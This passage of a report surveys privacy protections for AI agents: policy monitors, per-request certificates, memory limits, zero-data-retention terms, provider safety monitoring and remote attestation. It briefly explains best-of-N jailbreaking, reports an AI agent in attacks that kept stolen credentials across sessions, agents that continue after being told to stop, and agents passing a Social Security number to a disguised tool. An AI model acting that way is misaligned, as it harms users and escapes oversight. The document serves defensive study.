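Attacks on purpose limitation still never succeeded, but only because the added errors did not affect the purpose labels. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a tool is labeled with the wrong purpose. A general tool for sending email is harder to label than one named "send marketing email", because it could serve almost any purpose. Even without the purpose rule, at most 19% of the attacks on purpose succeeded, because the consent rule usually caught the same events.

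The minimisation rule covers what the agent sends to a tool but not the data the tool returns. A call that searches the mailbox for "clinic appointment" contains nothing sensitive, but the result includes Ana's diagnosis. The rule would apply to the diagnosis only if the agent included it in a later call.

### A privacy policy compared with the agent's traffic

A user can run a similar check without the developer's help if the agent's control program is on the user's computer. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that reads the traffic between that program, the model and outside services, and compares it with a company's published privacy policy.

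Four language models first translate the policy into entries with five parts: a type of data, how the company collects it, why, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps an entry if at least three of the models found it. Suppose each model is right with probability α and the models err independently. An entry that m out of M models support is then correct with probability

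1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2m − M)).

With α = 0.8 and three votes out of four, this gives 0.94. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealisation, since models may share training data. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the true figure is lower.

Privacy policies describe purposes in phrases such as "to provide and improve our services", which a program cannot match to a particular tool call. Zheng and colleagues therefore reduce purpose to two values. Data is "relevant" if it appears again later in the task, for instance in another tool call, and "irrelevant" if it does not. A leak can therefore count as proper use. If the agent copies Ana's diagnosis into a request to a map service, that request itself makes the diagnosis "relevant". The rule on recipients might still catch the leak, but not if the policy allows sharing with "service providers" in general.

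AudAgent also has to infer retention. It starts a clock when the agent collects a piece of data, notes the time whenever the data reappears, and restarts the clock if the agent collects it again. A phone number collected at 10:00 that reappears at 10:03 gets a retention period of three minutes, which is only a minimum. If the number reappears after 40 days under a policy that promises deletion within 30, the user has evidence of a breach. But a copy that sits in a provider's log never reappears in the traffic, so AudAgent gives it a retention period of zero.

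In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave four agents an invented US Social Security number and a web search tool disguised as a tool for saving files. The GPT-4o agent refused to pass the number on, and the DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation first. The Claude and Gemini agents passed it on without a warning. AudAgent can block all of these transfers with a built-in rule, because it inspects the data leaving the computer rather than relying on the tool's description. None of the four companies' privacy policies explicitly protected Social Security numbers, so a check against the policies alone would not have been enough.

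AudAgent added between 0.12 and 0.51 seconds to a task. Its main weakness is recognising personal data, which it does with Presidio. It found 75% of the personal data in one set of 100 test prompts and 52% in a harder set of 100 text samples. Zheng and colleagues prove that data that passes the audit complies with the policy, but the proof assumes that AudAgent detects every sensitive item the policy covers.

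### A certificate for each request

An agent's login often permits much more than its user has asked for. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) narrows these permissions for each request. All tool calls go through a gateway, a server that can refuse them. When the user makes a request, the gateway issues a short-lived certificate that lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the records it concerns, limits on the actions' effects, and an expiry time, which is five minutes in the paper's example.

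For the appointment, a certificate might allow the agent to read messages from the clinic and change one booking. The gateway would hide the tool for exporting the mailbox, then check each call the agent proposes against the certificate. Depending on the result and the risk, the gateway can refuse the call, ask the user to clarify, save a draft for approval or carry out the action. It derives the certificate only from the user's message, so text inside an email cannot grant permission.

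Zhu and Wang separate two guarantees. The first is that the certificate can never give the agent more access than its login already has, even if the model that interprets the request makes a mistake. The second, that the agent stays within the request, is harder to provide because the certificate must describe the request accurately and each tool must do no more than its description allows. They also assume that no call bypasses the gateway, that nobody has compromised the gateway, and that the server's operator is not malicious.

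They first tested the gateway on 176 scripted tasks, 74 of them attacks or ambiguous requests, using certificates they had written themselves. The gateway hid every unjustified high-risk tool and accepted no action that went beyond the request. They then had three open-weight models write the certificates and choose the actions. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the gateway executed no unsafe action, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts for a person to review. In 108 trials with ordinary requests, it completed none outright and produced 36 drafts.

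Most of the difficulty was in the details of the certificates. In a separate test, the models identified the right kind of action for 73% to 85% of requests but the right records for only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang recalculated the results with stricter checks, which removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the useful ones from 36 to 15. They designed those checks after seeing the failures, so the checks may work less well on new cases. They also did not run the same models without certificates, and the gateway's older safeguards already turned risky changes into drafts, so it is unknown how much the certificates contributed to the absence of unsafe actions.

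The certificate governs only tool calls. Zhu and Wang concede that it is evidence for a single decision about an action, "not proof that every downstream use of returned data satisfies a privacy purpose". Once the gateway has let the agent read the clinic's email, the certificate does not control whether Ana's diagnosis ends up in a summary, the developer's trace or the provider's logs.

### Limits on what an agent remembers

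*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this gap by separating what an agent may read from what it may keep. Suppose a user asks, "Do I have a meeting reminder?" The agent may need to read a notification that contains a name, a place and a phone number, but the answer is only yes or no. Under this approach, nothing else from the notification may enter the agent's reusable state, which includes its plans, summaries, memories and messages to other agents.

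A small language model reads the user's request, without seeing the retrieved data, and proposes which results the task needs. Conventional software then compiles this proposal into a program made up of fixed types of steps. Some steps extract a fact from the source, such as whether an item exists, how many items there are or what value a field has. Later steps can combine these facts but cannot read the source again. The program also declares which results may leave it, and the system rebuilds the agent's reusable state from those results alone. For the appointment, these results might be the date, the department and the booking reference.

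Chen and colleagues prove a form of noninterference, the condition that a secret makes no observable difference. For a program P and two retrieved texts O₁ and O₂, the property is:

if every extraction step that feeds an output of P gives the same result for O₁ and O₂, the facts in reusable state are the same for both.

The agent's memory would therefore contain the same facts whether or not the clinic's email included the line about Ana. This follows from the program's structure, provided that the extraction steps work correctly and P specifies the right things.

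On the researchers' own benchmark of 1,200 cases in three agent frameworks, Purpose IR kept unauthorised content out of reusable state in 99.6% of cases. In 83.3% of cases it also preserved the result the task needed, compared with 55.8% for the best alternative, an information-flow control system called Fides. Most of the privacy protection came from the last step, which rebuilds the state from the declared outputs alone. Without that step, the privacy figure fell to 34.9%.

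Purpose IR was also tested on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 situations in which an agent has to act on sensitive information. It produced an action that was both private and helpful in 77.3% of them, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method. Fides protected privacy in 95.9% of cases, compared with 86.6% for Purpose IR, but was helpful in only 37.3%.

Purpose IR limits what enters memory, but its programs set no expiry date for entries and do not control which later tasks read them. A note that the patient has an appointment in the kidney department may be necessary for the booking but inappropriate for a shopping task a month later. Keeping separate memories for different tasks, as the AEPD recommends, would help. A developer could also attach allowed purposes to each saved note, as Byun and Li do with database items, but this would work only if the agent stated its purpose honestly when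 it read the note.

C-Trace's erasure rule covers what an agent discloses from memory after a deletion request. Without the monitor, agents disclosed an erased person's details in 64% to 96% of the relevant attacks with jailbreak prompts. But the rule checks only disclosure, so an operator can pass without ever deleting the record, as long as no later event reveals it.

### Paraphrases, wrong purposes and missing events

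A rule about health data can work only on text that the software recognises as health data. The clinic's email might say that Ana "is at the hospital every Monday, Wednesday and Friday", which names no illness, but many readers would guess dialysis. The agent may then rephrase the line in a summary, and the software would have to recognise that version too. Kahani and colleagues introduced random errors, which are probably milder than these failures because a detector that misses a particular phrasing is likely to miss it every time. They suggest blocking events when the category of high-risk data is unclear, which would also block some legitimate events.

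A correct category can still be too coarse. In the hospital example, the policy allows health data for treatment. The label "health" fits both the patient's diagnosis and her sister's, and the minimisation rule doesn't depend on whose data it is.

Purpose IR avoids much of this problem because it lists what may pass instead of trying to recognise everything that may not, but it depends more on understanding the request. Chen and colleagues tested this on 300 requests that combined several facts or conditions. The program matched the request in 194 cases with the small 0.8-billion-parameter model they normally use, and in 288 with a 27-billion-parameter model. None of the wrong programs released private data in this test, so the errors made the agent less useful without exposing anyone. A program that asked for too much would be more serious, because the system would release the excess as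 instructed.

The ICO's warning about overly broad purposes also applies to machine-readable purposes. If a user asks for help with email in general, a certificate narrow enough to protect Ana would constantly interrupt the user, while one broad enough to be convenient would allow almost anything.

Even with perfect labels and purposes, a monitor can check only the events that reach it. AudAgent cannot monitor an agent whose control program runs on a company's servers, because that traffic does not pass through the user's computer. Zheng and colleagues also assume that model providers and tools follow the agreed procedures. If a provider copies the clinic's email into a training set, none of these traces will record it. A clean trace can show that the agent did not send certain data to certain tools, but not whether the provider retained, logged or trained on the data it received.

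Outside verifiers usually get the trace from the developer they are checking. C-Trace includes a version of its rules that an auditor can run on a stored trace with standard software, and this version agreed with the live monitor on all 720 test traces. The auditor can therefore repeat the monitor's judgement, but cannot tell whether the developer left events out. Auditors can still check some conditions against a log they know to be incomplete. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that checks what it can, such as the order and timing of events, and lists the remaining conditions, including those about purpose, for someone to check by other means.

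The AEPD's concern about activity logs applies to these checks too. C-Trace's audit log includes the events that C-Trace blocked, so an attempt to send Ana's diagnosis to the wrong tool can leave another copy of the diagnosis in the log. Zhu and Wang recommend recording identifiers and hashes (short codes computed from the text) instead of the text. This protects Ana better, but an auditor who has only an email's hash cannot read the email to judge whether the agent needed to open it.

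## Zero data retention promises and their exceptions

None of the monitors described so far can detect what an inference provider does with the clinic's email after the agent sends it, so customers mostly rely on the provider's terms. Under the strictest terms available, called zero data retention (ZDR), the provider commits not to store prompts and responses after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions.

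The patient cannot get ZDR herself. OpenAI's ZDR controls do not apply to its consumer plans, free or paid, according to Axios, and Anthropic also excludes its consumer plans. Both companies offer ZDR to organisations that build on their models, but only after approving them. Suppose, then, that the patient's agent comes from a small developer that has obtained ZDR from the company whose model it uses.

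### What ZDR covers

OpenAI gives approved customers a choice of two controls. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs but leaves every feature available. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also keeps content out of those logs, but it switches off the setting that would store a response for later use. Customers can apply either control to a whole organisation or to one project, and can exempt individual projects.

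Even with ZDR on, coverage depends on the endpoint, the address to which a program sends a particular kind of request. The main endpoints for sending a prompt and getting a response are eligible, but those for uploaded files, searchable document collections, stored conversations and agents are not. These generally keep content until someone deletes it. If the developer stores the clinic's email in a document collection for the agent to search later, OpenAI keeps the email despite the ZDR agreement.

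Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar division. Under what the company now calls Legacy ZDR, it does not store prompts or responses "at rest" after returning the response. But many features an agent's developer might want are ineligible, including file storage, code execution and the connector that links a model to outside tools. Anthropic's hosted agents are also ineligible, and transcripts of their sessions persist until the customer deletes them.

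Some of these exclusions are easy to miss. Recent versions of Anthropic's web search tool run code to filter their results, so they fall outside ZDR unless the developer changes a setting. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its systems to block ineligible features, so a developer with ZDR could add one tool and lose the protection for the clinic's email without being notified. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for US health data, which is stricter, most requests that use an uncovered feature get an error message.

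The definition of "zero" also varies. OpenAI allows its 24-hour prompt cache under ZDR, and its main endpoint has a background mode that writes the response to disk for about ten minutes. Anthropic holds its prompt cache in memory, deletes it after expiry, and considers this compatible with ZDR. It classes another feature, message threads, as ineligible, although that feature also keeps the conversation only in memory, encrypted, for at most an hour after its last use.

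Safety review creates further exceptions. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspect image for manual review, even under ZDR. US law requires it to report such material. Anthropic's exception is wider, because it may keep the inputs and outputs of any session its automated systems flag, for up to two years. If a classifier wrongly flagged a line about Ana's medication, her diagnosis could stay on Anthropic's servers long after the appointment. Anthropic also keeps the classifiers' results for ZDR customers to enforce its usage policy.

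OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for a particular model from specific customers after notifying them in writing. One replacement, Safety Retention, applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It allows OpenAI to keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

Neither company's zero data retention promise covers outside tools that the agent contacts. If the developer uses Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor and its terms apply instead of Anthropic's.

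### Training is a separate promise

OpenAI lists all its developer endpoints as "not used for training", including those that store content until someone deletes it. Anthropic says it never trains on retained data without the customer's express permission. Both promises apply even to business customers who have not asked for zero data retention.

The table compares the main terms with the three claims about retrieved data. The last two rows describe arrangements the companies introduced in 2026.

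| Term | Not retained | Not logged | Not used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default no-training promise | No | No | Yes, unless the customer agrees |
| OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring | No, since features may store content | Yes, except flagged images | Separate promise |
| OpenAI's ZDR | Yes on eligible endpoints, apart from caches and short-lived storage | Yes, except flagged images | Separate promise |
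| Anthropic's Legacy ZDR | Yes for eligible features, apart from caches and flagged sessions | Yes, except flagged sessions | Separate promise |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Only after 30 days, with exceptions | No | Separate promise |
| ZDR with customer-held storage | Not by the provider, but the customer keeps a copy | No, because the customer holds the log | Separate promise |

Some customers doubt that a ban on training is enough. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many security experts think AI companies could learn how their customers operate and use this to improve future models without training on the data directly. For example, a company could study which tasks its model fails at and write training examples for them. Whether that breaks a promise not to train on customer data depends on how the contract defines training.

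### The dispute over safety monitoring

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. The rule now covers Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their later versions. Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that checks each prompt separately and keeps no record of it cannot detect that they all came from the same person.

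Anthropic's second argument is that an intruder who steals an honest company's login can split an attack into tasks that look like ordinary work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent involved in attacks on roughly 50 organisations delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case illustrates the threat but does not show how many more such attacks a 30-day log would catch.

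The June rule limited who could read the data. Anthropic said its staff could see a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that prevents copying and exporting, and a log they cannot alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it longer. These controls are sensible, but Anthropic runs all of them. Eligible customers could, however, add their own encryption keys and receive records of access.

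In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule essential but predicted that customers would dislike it and that it could harm the business, especially if competitors did not do the same. One adviser to business customers told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". Banks, hospitals and law firms often have their own duties of confidentiality, which still apply even if a supplier has a good reason for keeping their data.

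OpenAI responded in August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The company accepted much of Anthropic's argument. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access and security tools in another. OpenAI also wanted to detect agents that drift from their instructions over a long task, such as one that continues after the user has told it to stop. But it did not agree that the provider's staff needed access to the content. Forlini reports that OpenAI also saw an opening to win customers from Anthropic.

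Anthropic soon changed its approach. On 1 September, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the monitored data in the customer's own cloud account. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. The system's public beta opened on 23 November, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). The 30-day rule still applies to organisations that don't use the new system, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception.

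By the end of the year, the two companies had reached similar designs, and both had accepted that somebody must keep the content for a while. In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, had said that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, as reported in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS.

Anthropic's original rule had one advantage over both newer systems. A provider that holds the log can investigate a customer that is dishonest or has lost control of its account. If the customer holds the log, the provider has to rely on automated flags and whatever the customer chooses to report.

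### Where the content and the keys go

When the developer's agent sends the clinic's email to OpenAI, the model has to process it as ordinary text, however the email is stored. Under the ZDR version of Private Safety Processing, the content then goes into storage that the developer controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together for patterns such as repeated attempts to get round a safeguard.

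If these systems identify a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the content, and uses this information to decide whether to act against the account. The developer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. It can choose to send OpenAI some of the content as part of an appeal. OpenAI still makes an exception for suspected child abuse images, which it keeps for manual review.

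A second version keeps the content on OpenAI's infrastructure. In August, OpenAI said customers would control the encryption keys and its staff would have no copy, so staff could not read the stored data. In its current developer documentation, OpenAI calls this version Private Retention and describes encrypted logs that are excluded from human review "unless required by applicable law". This exclusion is a rule about what staff may do, so it protects the data less than denying them the keys would. OpenAI can also move a ZDR customer to this version for particular models after giving written notice.

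Customer-held keys protect stored data from people who lack permission to decrypt it, but not from the monitoring software, which must read the text to assess it. The customer therefore still has to trust that this software sends out only the alert.

Anthropic's system differs mainly in what happens after a flag. It creates a "Safety Case", which according to Pogorelec contains neither prompts nor responses, and the customer's security team retrieves it. According to Abdullahi, the team then reviews the flagged transcripts itself and reports back to Anthropic. Many of the customers Anthropic consulted had asked for this because only their own staff were cleared to read material such as privileged legal documents.

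In its September announcement, Anthropic made customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review three separate options. If a developer says only that it uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the patient can't tell which of these protections are on. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, so the customer has to trust a different company.

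The new arrangement also changes what ZDR means. Anthropic explains that "not stored" here means "not stored by Anthropic", because the data goes to the customer's storage. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after this transfer. But Anthropic's documentation still has a general exception that lets the company keep flagged sessions for up to two years even under ZDR, and the exception does not exclude customers of the new system. A customer would need to settle in its contract which statement prevails.

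These designs let customers check more than they could before. Customers can see what is in their storage and set their own access rules. With audit logging on, they can also see when the provider's software opened a file, so the developer would have a record if it read the clinic's email at three in the morning.

The record would end there, without showing what the software did with the text or whether another copy of the email stayed on the provider's servers when the first one moved to the customer's storage. Gogia considered OpenAI's design entirely feasible and thought the hard part was verifying it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the abstract of his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technologies such as encryption and remote attestation, in which hardware reports what software it is running, give stronger guarantees than policy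 alone. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

For Ana, customer-held storage may be worse than the older kind of ZDR. Before, the developer might have processed the clinic's email without keeping it, and the provider would have kept nothing either. Now the developer has to store the email so that the provider's software can monitor it. A bank may be able to protect such an archive better than its AI supplier could, but a three-person company that makes scheduling agents probably can't.

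### A court order to keep deleted chats

A company that intends to delete data may not be allowed to. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles. They argued that OpenAI was destroying some of this evidence, because people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their chats afterwards.

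On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output log data that it would normally delete, until the court decided otherwise. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered chats in ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including temporary chats, and the data of developers without zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its commitments to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June.

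Customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt, as were developers who used ZDR endpoints. The ZDR developers were exempt because an order to stop deleting logs has no effect on content that is never logged. Suppose the patient had pasted the clinic's email into ordinary ChatGPT in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening. OpenAI would normally have erased the chat within 30 days, but under the order it had to keep the text, including the line about Ana, who had no part in the lawsuit and no reason to know about the case.

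OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that Judge Wang signed in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside for the lawsuit, and to go on preserving the chats of certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

In November 2025 Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed a sample of this size when the publishers wanted 120 million. It later argued that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant and that it should search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. Judge Wang held that removing identifying details and restricting who could see the chats gave users enough protection, and Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

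Identifying details are harder to remove from chats than from a table with a column of names. "My sister Ana is on dialysis and drives me on Thursdays" identifies her to anyone who knows the family, even without her name. This made the restrictions on access important. Most of the people who could read the chats were lawyers and experts bound by a court order.

The case shows how never storing a record differs in practice from promising to delete it. A deletion promise depends on what happens while the record is stored, and a lawsuit can extend storage for reasons unrelated to the person in the record. The same risk arises when the customer stores the data. A court that could not obtain the clinic's email from a ZDR provider might order the developer to preserve or hand over its own copy.

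### A company that changes hands

Insolvency can also take stored data out of the control of the people who made the original promise. Character.AI, an AI companion service, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December the company announced a winning auction bid of more than $32 million for its platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still needs the court's approval. The company says that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

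A buyer may agree to keep the old privacy policy, and a court can make this a condition of the sale. Even so, users' data ends up with a company they didn't choose to trust. The developer of the patient's agent could fail in the same way, and its archive of fetched emails might then be one of the few assets it could sell. An inference provider's ZDR would limit the provider's copies but not the developer's.

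### What a contract gives a customer

A ZDR agreement makes the provider liable for breaking it. The customer may be able to claim damages or end the contract, and the prospect of losing large customers gives the provider a reason to build its systems properly. If the agreement includes a right to audit, the customer can send someone to inspect those systems, or at least demand documents about them. The auditor can use the agreement's definitions to decide what to test, such as whether a named endpoint writes prompts to disk.

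Before the customer can use any of these rights over a lost email, it has to discover that something went wrong. Even finding the email on the provider's servers might not prove a breach. The provider could reply that a classifier had flagged the session, that the developer had used an ineligible tool, or that a court had ordered preservation. To judge the reply, the customer would need its own record of the settings and features in use that day and the provider's record of why it kept the email. Ana, whose diagnosis is in the email, is not a party to the contract and would normally see neither record.

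The agreement sets out the provider's obligations, but the customer signs it before the clinic's email arrives, so it can't show what the provider did with that email. Even a provider that means to comply can retain data by mistake, because each request has to carry the right setting through the developer's code, any router and the provider's own systems. Tests with planted secrets have found cases where zero data retention flags were ignored.

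## How remote attestation shows what software handled the data

A customer with a zero data retention agreement still cannot see the software that reads the clinic's email. Remote attestation provides some evidence about that software. Before sending the email, a phone or an agent can require a signed statement from the server's hardware identifying the program it is running. If the program isn't on an approved list, the phone or agent doesn't send the email.

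### From a hash to an encrypted email

The owner of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory, because the operating system controls every program on the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that blocks this access. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how a TEE isolates a program so that outside software, including the operating system, cannot read or change the program's data. The TEE also encrypts the memory the program uses, so the server's owner would find only scrambled data there. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the chip creates a new memory key each time the TEE starts and destroys it when the TEE stops. However, attackers with physical access to a machine have found ways around this protection.

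Besides isolation, the patient needs to know which program is running, since the isolated program might itself save her email. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into the TEE. Changing a single character of the program produces a different hash. The chip signs the measurement with a private key that it derives from built-in secrets. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

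An old signature could still mislead the client, because the server might have run the approved program last week and a different one today. The client therefore sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the chip includes it in what it signs. Duddu and He write the resulting attestation σ as:

σ = Sign(sk, Hash(code), nonce)

where sk is the chip's private key. In practice the signed report also includes a public encryption key that the program generated inside the TEE. Without it, the client would know that the approved program was running somewhere, but the server's owner could still direct the email to another machine. With it, the client can encrypt the email so that only the attested program can read it.

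According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), the client has to check that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates, that the measurement matches a reference value the client trusts, and that the nonce is the one it just sent. If all three checks pass, the client has evidence that the server started with the approved software in a genuine TEE, but no evidence yet about anything the program loaded afterwards. A program that later downloads and runs new code can keep its original measurement, so a careful design has to prevent this.

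In theory, cryptography could protect the email without special hardware, because some methods let a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. But Duddu and He report that running language models this way takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). Inside a TEE, the model processes readable text, so it can work at a practical speed, but the patient has to trust both the chip and the code.

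### Bringing the GPU into the chain

Large language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). If only the central processor had a TEE, it would have to send the email to the GPU unencrypted, and the machine's owner could intercept it.

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that closes this gap. Each GPU uses its own Nvidia-certified key to sign a report on its firmware and settings. Software in the central processor's TEE checks this report and then opens an encrypted connection to the GPU. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Google Cloud combines Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX, which turns a whole virtual machine into a TEE, to protect data along the entire path.

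A client can check the GPU's report directly or leave this to the program in the TEE. If it relies on the program, the client has to know that the program performs the check. If the program skipped it, the processor's attestation would still be valid, but the email might go to a GPU with its protections switched off.

### One request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It is the most fully documented service of this kind. Apple's starting point was that researchers generally cannot verify a cloud service's claim that it doesn't log user data, and could not detect a new version that began to log it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for the system:

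- Stateless computation: PCC uses personal data only to fulfil the request and keeps none of it after returning the response, even for debugging.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical limits protect the data, without relying on outside components such as load balancers.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no way to bypass the protections, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one user's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system.
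- Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the production servers run the same software.

Suppose the patient asks her iPhone to work out a new date from the clinic's email, and the phone needs a larger model. The phone builds a request from the prompt, the model's name and some settings, and attaches a single-use credential. The credential is based on blind signatures, which let Apple confirm a request is valid without learning who sent it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.

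Apple's load balancer then offers the phone a small set of servers, which Apple calls nodes. An attacker who had taken over one node would want to steer the patient's request to it, but the load balancer can't identify which request is hers. The phone also encrypts its request only for the nodes in this set, so one compromised node could read only a small share of all requests. Apple designed the selection so that auditors can test it statistically for bias.

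The phone checks each node's certificate and compares the node's measurement with the releases in a transparency log, a public record from which Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. The phone encrypts the request's key only for nodes that pass, so the load balancer and other equipment along the route cannot read the email.

On the node, a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave guards the decryption keys. The node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and nobody can add code while the node is running. This addresses the problem of software that changes after it is measured. The node also has no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in to a server and inspect it. During an outage, Apple's engineers see only a restricted set of performance figures.

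Ordinary server software can copy a whole prompt into a log with one line of code. PCC has no general-purpose logging facility. Only log entries and metrics with a structure that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the node, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the program that filters them among the components whose source code Apple has published. Apple says it still collects the approximate size of the request and response, the features used and the time taken, but that it does not link these to the user's account.

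After sending the response, the node deletes the request, and it periodically recycles the areas of memory that handle user data. The Secure Enclave also generates new random encryption keys for the node's data storage at every reboot and does not save the old ones. If a software bug left a copy of the clinic's email in that storage, the copy would become unreadable at the next reboot. Until then, the rest of the system would have to protect it.

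The phone's checks also depend on the node's hardware matching its certificate. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, checks the server again at the data centre, and has an outside observer monitor the process. An independent auditor examines how Apple sets up and protects the nodes, but Apple notes that these audits do not assess its AI services.

In this original version, Apple designs the chip, writes the software, approves each release and runs the data centre. Commercial TEEs usually divide these roles, so that a chip maker vouches for what a cloud company runs. iPhone owners already rely on Apple for the phone that performs the check, so they have few new parties to trust. But because Apple also certifies the hardware, the certificate is not an independent check against dishonesty by Apple itself.

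### Agentic work on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to data centres it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and agents' use of tools, would run on Google Cloud. The models build on technology from Google's Gemini family. The extension is meant for work such as an agent reading a mailbox and changing a booking.

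The hardware consists of Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple kept the five requirements but decided that confidential computing alone was not enough to meet them. It also requires that researchers be able to inspect all the software, from the firmware and host operating system to the application. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the host software for this purpose. The node keeps its attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, and it restarts the shared inference software after a short time. Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google cannot substitute its own version.

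Apple also added protections against the hardware's suppliers and anyone who might tamper with the machines. For any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over, the software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the component or key on which all later checks rest. An attacker who stole Intel's signing key, for example, would still need a second signature from another vendor. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not break the chain of trust.

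The other protection is a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Apple can add entries to the ledger but cannot secretly change old ones. A genuine Intel chip can produce a valid signature anywhere, including in a machine that an attacker bought and modified. The ledger gives Apple its own list of the machines in the fleet, so Apple does not have to rely on Google to identify them.

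*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), a paper on what PCC can prove, points out that the move also requires users to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains. Both assessments can be right, because a second root makes an attestation harder to forge but each added supplier brings more code that could contain a flaw. An attacker who finds a flaw in approved firmware may not need to forge an attestation.

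Apple started PCC on Google Cloud without all of these protections. It announced that the service would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, but did not say which ones were missing. The service was already handling requests during the preview. On 6 July, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that some iOS 26 apps were using Google's servers after asking for permission. A patient who used an AI feature in one of these apps in July could not tell from Apple's announcement whether her request had the full set of protections. By mid-September Apple had released iOS 27 with a new Siri, which *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access in iOS* (Klosowski, 2026) describes as more powerful than the old one but with deeper access to what is on the phone.

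### Live services and published designs

Google has offered a comparable service, Private AI Compute, since November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, for features on users' devices. Google promises in *Private AI Compute* that nobody but the user can access the data, "not even Google". The Hacker News (2025) reports that the system uses an AMD-based TEE to encrypt memory and isolate it from the host machine.

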